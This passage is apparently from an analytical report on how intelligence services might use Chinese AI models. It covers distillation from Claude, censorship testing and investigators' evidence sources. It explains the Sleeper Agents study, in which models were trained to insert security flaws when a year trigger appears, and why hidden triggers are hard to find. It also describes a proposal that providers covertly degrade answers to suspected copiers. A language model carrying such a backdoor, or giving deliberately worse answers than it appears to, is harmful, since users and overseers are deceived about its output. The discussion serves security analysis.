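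The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable was available to the public for only about 18 days before Kimi K3's debut on 16 July, because of the American order that interrupted access in June. Data from those weeks could have improved the last stage of training but not provided the basis for the whole model. The list for Moonshot also includes one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone may download, so no provider could have blocked that copying.

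Billions of tokens is a small fraction of the trillions that developers use to train a large model. But a model learns much more from a worked solution to a hard programming problem than from an average web page, so that fraction could account for a large share of the improvement.

The agencies say distillation makes development "significantly shorter" but don't give a figure. Hacking offers a rough test, because Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, which makes that ability harder to distill. Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks after about four to five months, much the same lag as in other areas. This suggests that blocking distillation would delay Chinese developers by months rather than years. But this is only one case, and Moonshot may have distilled general skills from Claude that also help with hacking.

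The effect of blocking also depends on whether it would cause a fixed delay or permanently slow the pace of development. If it added two months to the development of every model, a lag of five months would become seven and stay there. If it made Chinese developers improve 20 per cent more slowly than American ones, the lag would grow by 2.4 months every year, and a service planning five years ahead would have to expect to be a year further behind by then.

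Providers can't easily block copying altogether, since each request may look like an ordinary programming question. So the agencies also recommend that providers subtly change their answers to suspected copiers, to make the copies less useful. This could harm honest customers the provider wrongly suspects. It would also give a spy using an account under a false name another reason to distrust a hosted model, because its answers might be deliberately worse than they look.

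### What may come inside the weights

A service that downloads a model also gets whatever its developer trained into it. Censorship is the easiest part to measure. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was more heavily censored in Chinese than in English. Its Chinese answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 per cent for its English answers. Those figures date from late 2025, so a service that uses a newer model should repeat the test.

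A service can test a Chinese model for censorship by asking it, in several languages, questions its analysts have already answered. Outright refusals are easy to spot, but if a summary reports nine of ten important facts and omits the one that embarrasses Beijing, nobody will notice without reading the original. Running the same documents through an American open-weight model would expose some of these omissions, though both models might leave out the same fact.

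Retraining can reduce a bias the service knows about, as Thomson Reuters found with its Qwen-based model, but removing behaviour that nobody has noticed is much harder. The House committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

A developer could, for example, train a model to behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training the models against prompts that brought it out made it harder to detect in some of them.

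Testers might guess a year but not an arbitrary phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word sequences, and a service that tried a billion a day would need about 27,000 years to try them all. Engineers who hold the weights can also look for unusual activity inside the network, which is more promising than guessing but might not find anything.

The danger of a backdoor depends on what the model does. With a translation model on an isolated network, somebody would have to get the trigger into a document it reads, and the likely result would be a mistranslation. An agent that breaks into foreign networks has an outside connection, so a hidden instruction could make it reveal the operation. A model that writes software for the service could leave flaws that remain after the service replaces the model. A cautious service might therefore use a Chinese model to read documents but have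 people or a second model check any code it writes.

The risk is smallest for Chinese services, which can question the developers directly. A Russian service has no such access and might be a target of Chinese espionage.

### What investigators can see without a provider's logs

Without a provider's logs, investigators have to start from the traces an operation leaves elsewhere. An intruder has to connect to the victim's network, where AI agents may be easier to notice than human hackers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Models have improved a lot since then, so this may no longer be true.

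The noise an attack makes also helps outsiders only if they can pick it out from other attacks. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2025, up from 2.4 million the year before. Attempts by one more group with a local model would be hard to notice among them.

Investigators can also target the machines that attackers use to reach their victims. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized the domains of a contractor group that ran QScan, a scanning system, and QTRouter, which relayed traffic to hide its origin. According to Kang Lee, QScan's many scanning machines reported to central domains, which made those domains a weak point. The group worked for a company in Nanjing, and the Justice Department listed NASA and the US Senate among the group's targets.

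The seizure would have worked just as well if a private copy of DeepSeek had been directing the scans, because the group would still have needed the relays and domains. But it came late, since the group had been operating since May 2018 and had broken into Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health in September 2024. Seizing a domain also would not disable a model running on a server in Nanjing.

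| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's logs | Requests, plans and failed attempts, sometimes before an attack | Work done with other models |
| The victim's network | How the intruder got in and what they took | The model, and the other victims |
| Seized or exposed servers | Tools, targets and sometimes clients | Work on machines the investigators never reach |
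| Human sources | Plans, and analysis on isolated networks | Anything the source has no access to |

The greatest loss is probably early warning. A provider that discovers a campaign against 30 organisations can warn all of them at once. Without a provider, each organisation has to find the intruder itself. If each had a 20 per cent chance, on average six would succeed and the other 24 would remain unaware unless the six shared what they had found.

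Outsiders may get no warning of work that involves no intrusion. If the contractor who tried to recruit informants in Syria had used a local model instead of Claude, the first outsiders to learn of the plan might have been the people the contractor approached.
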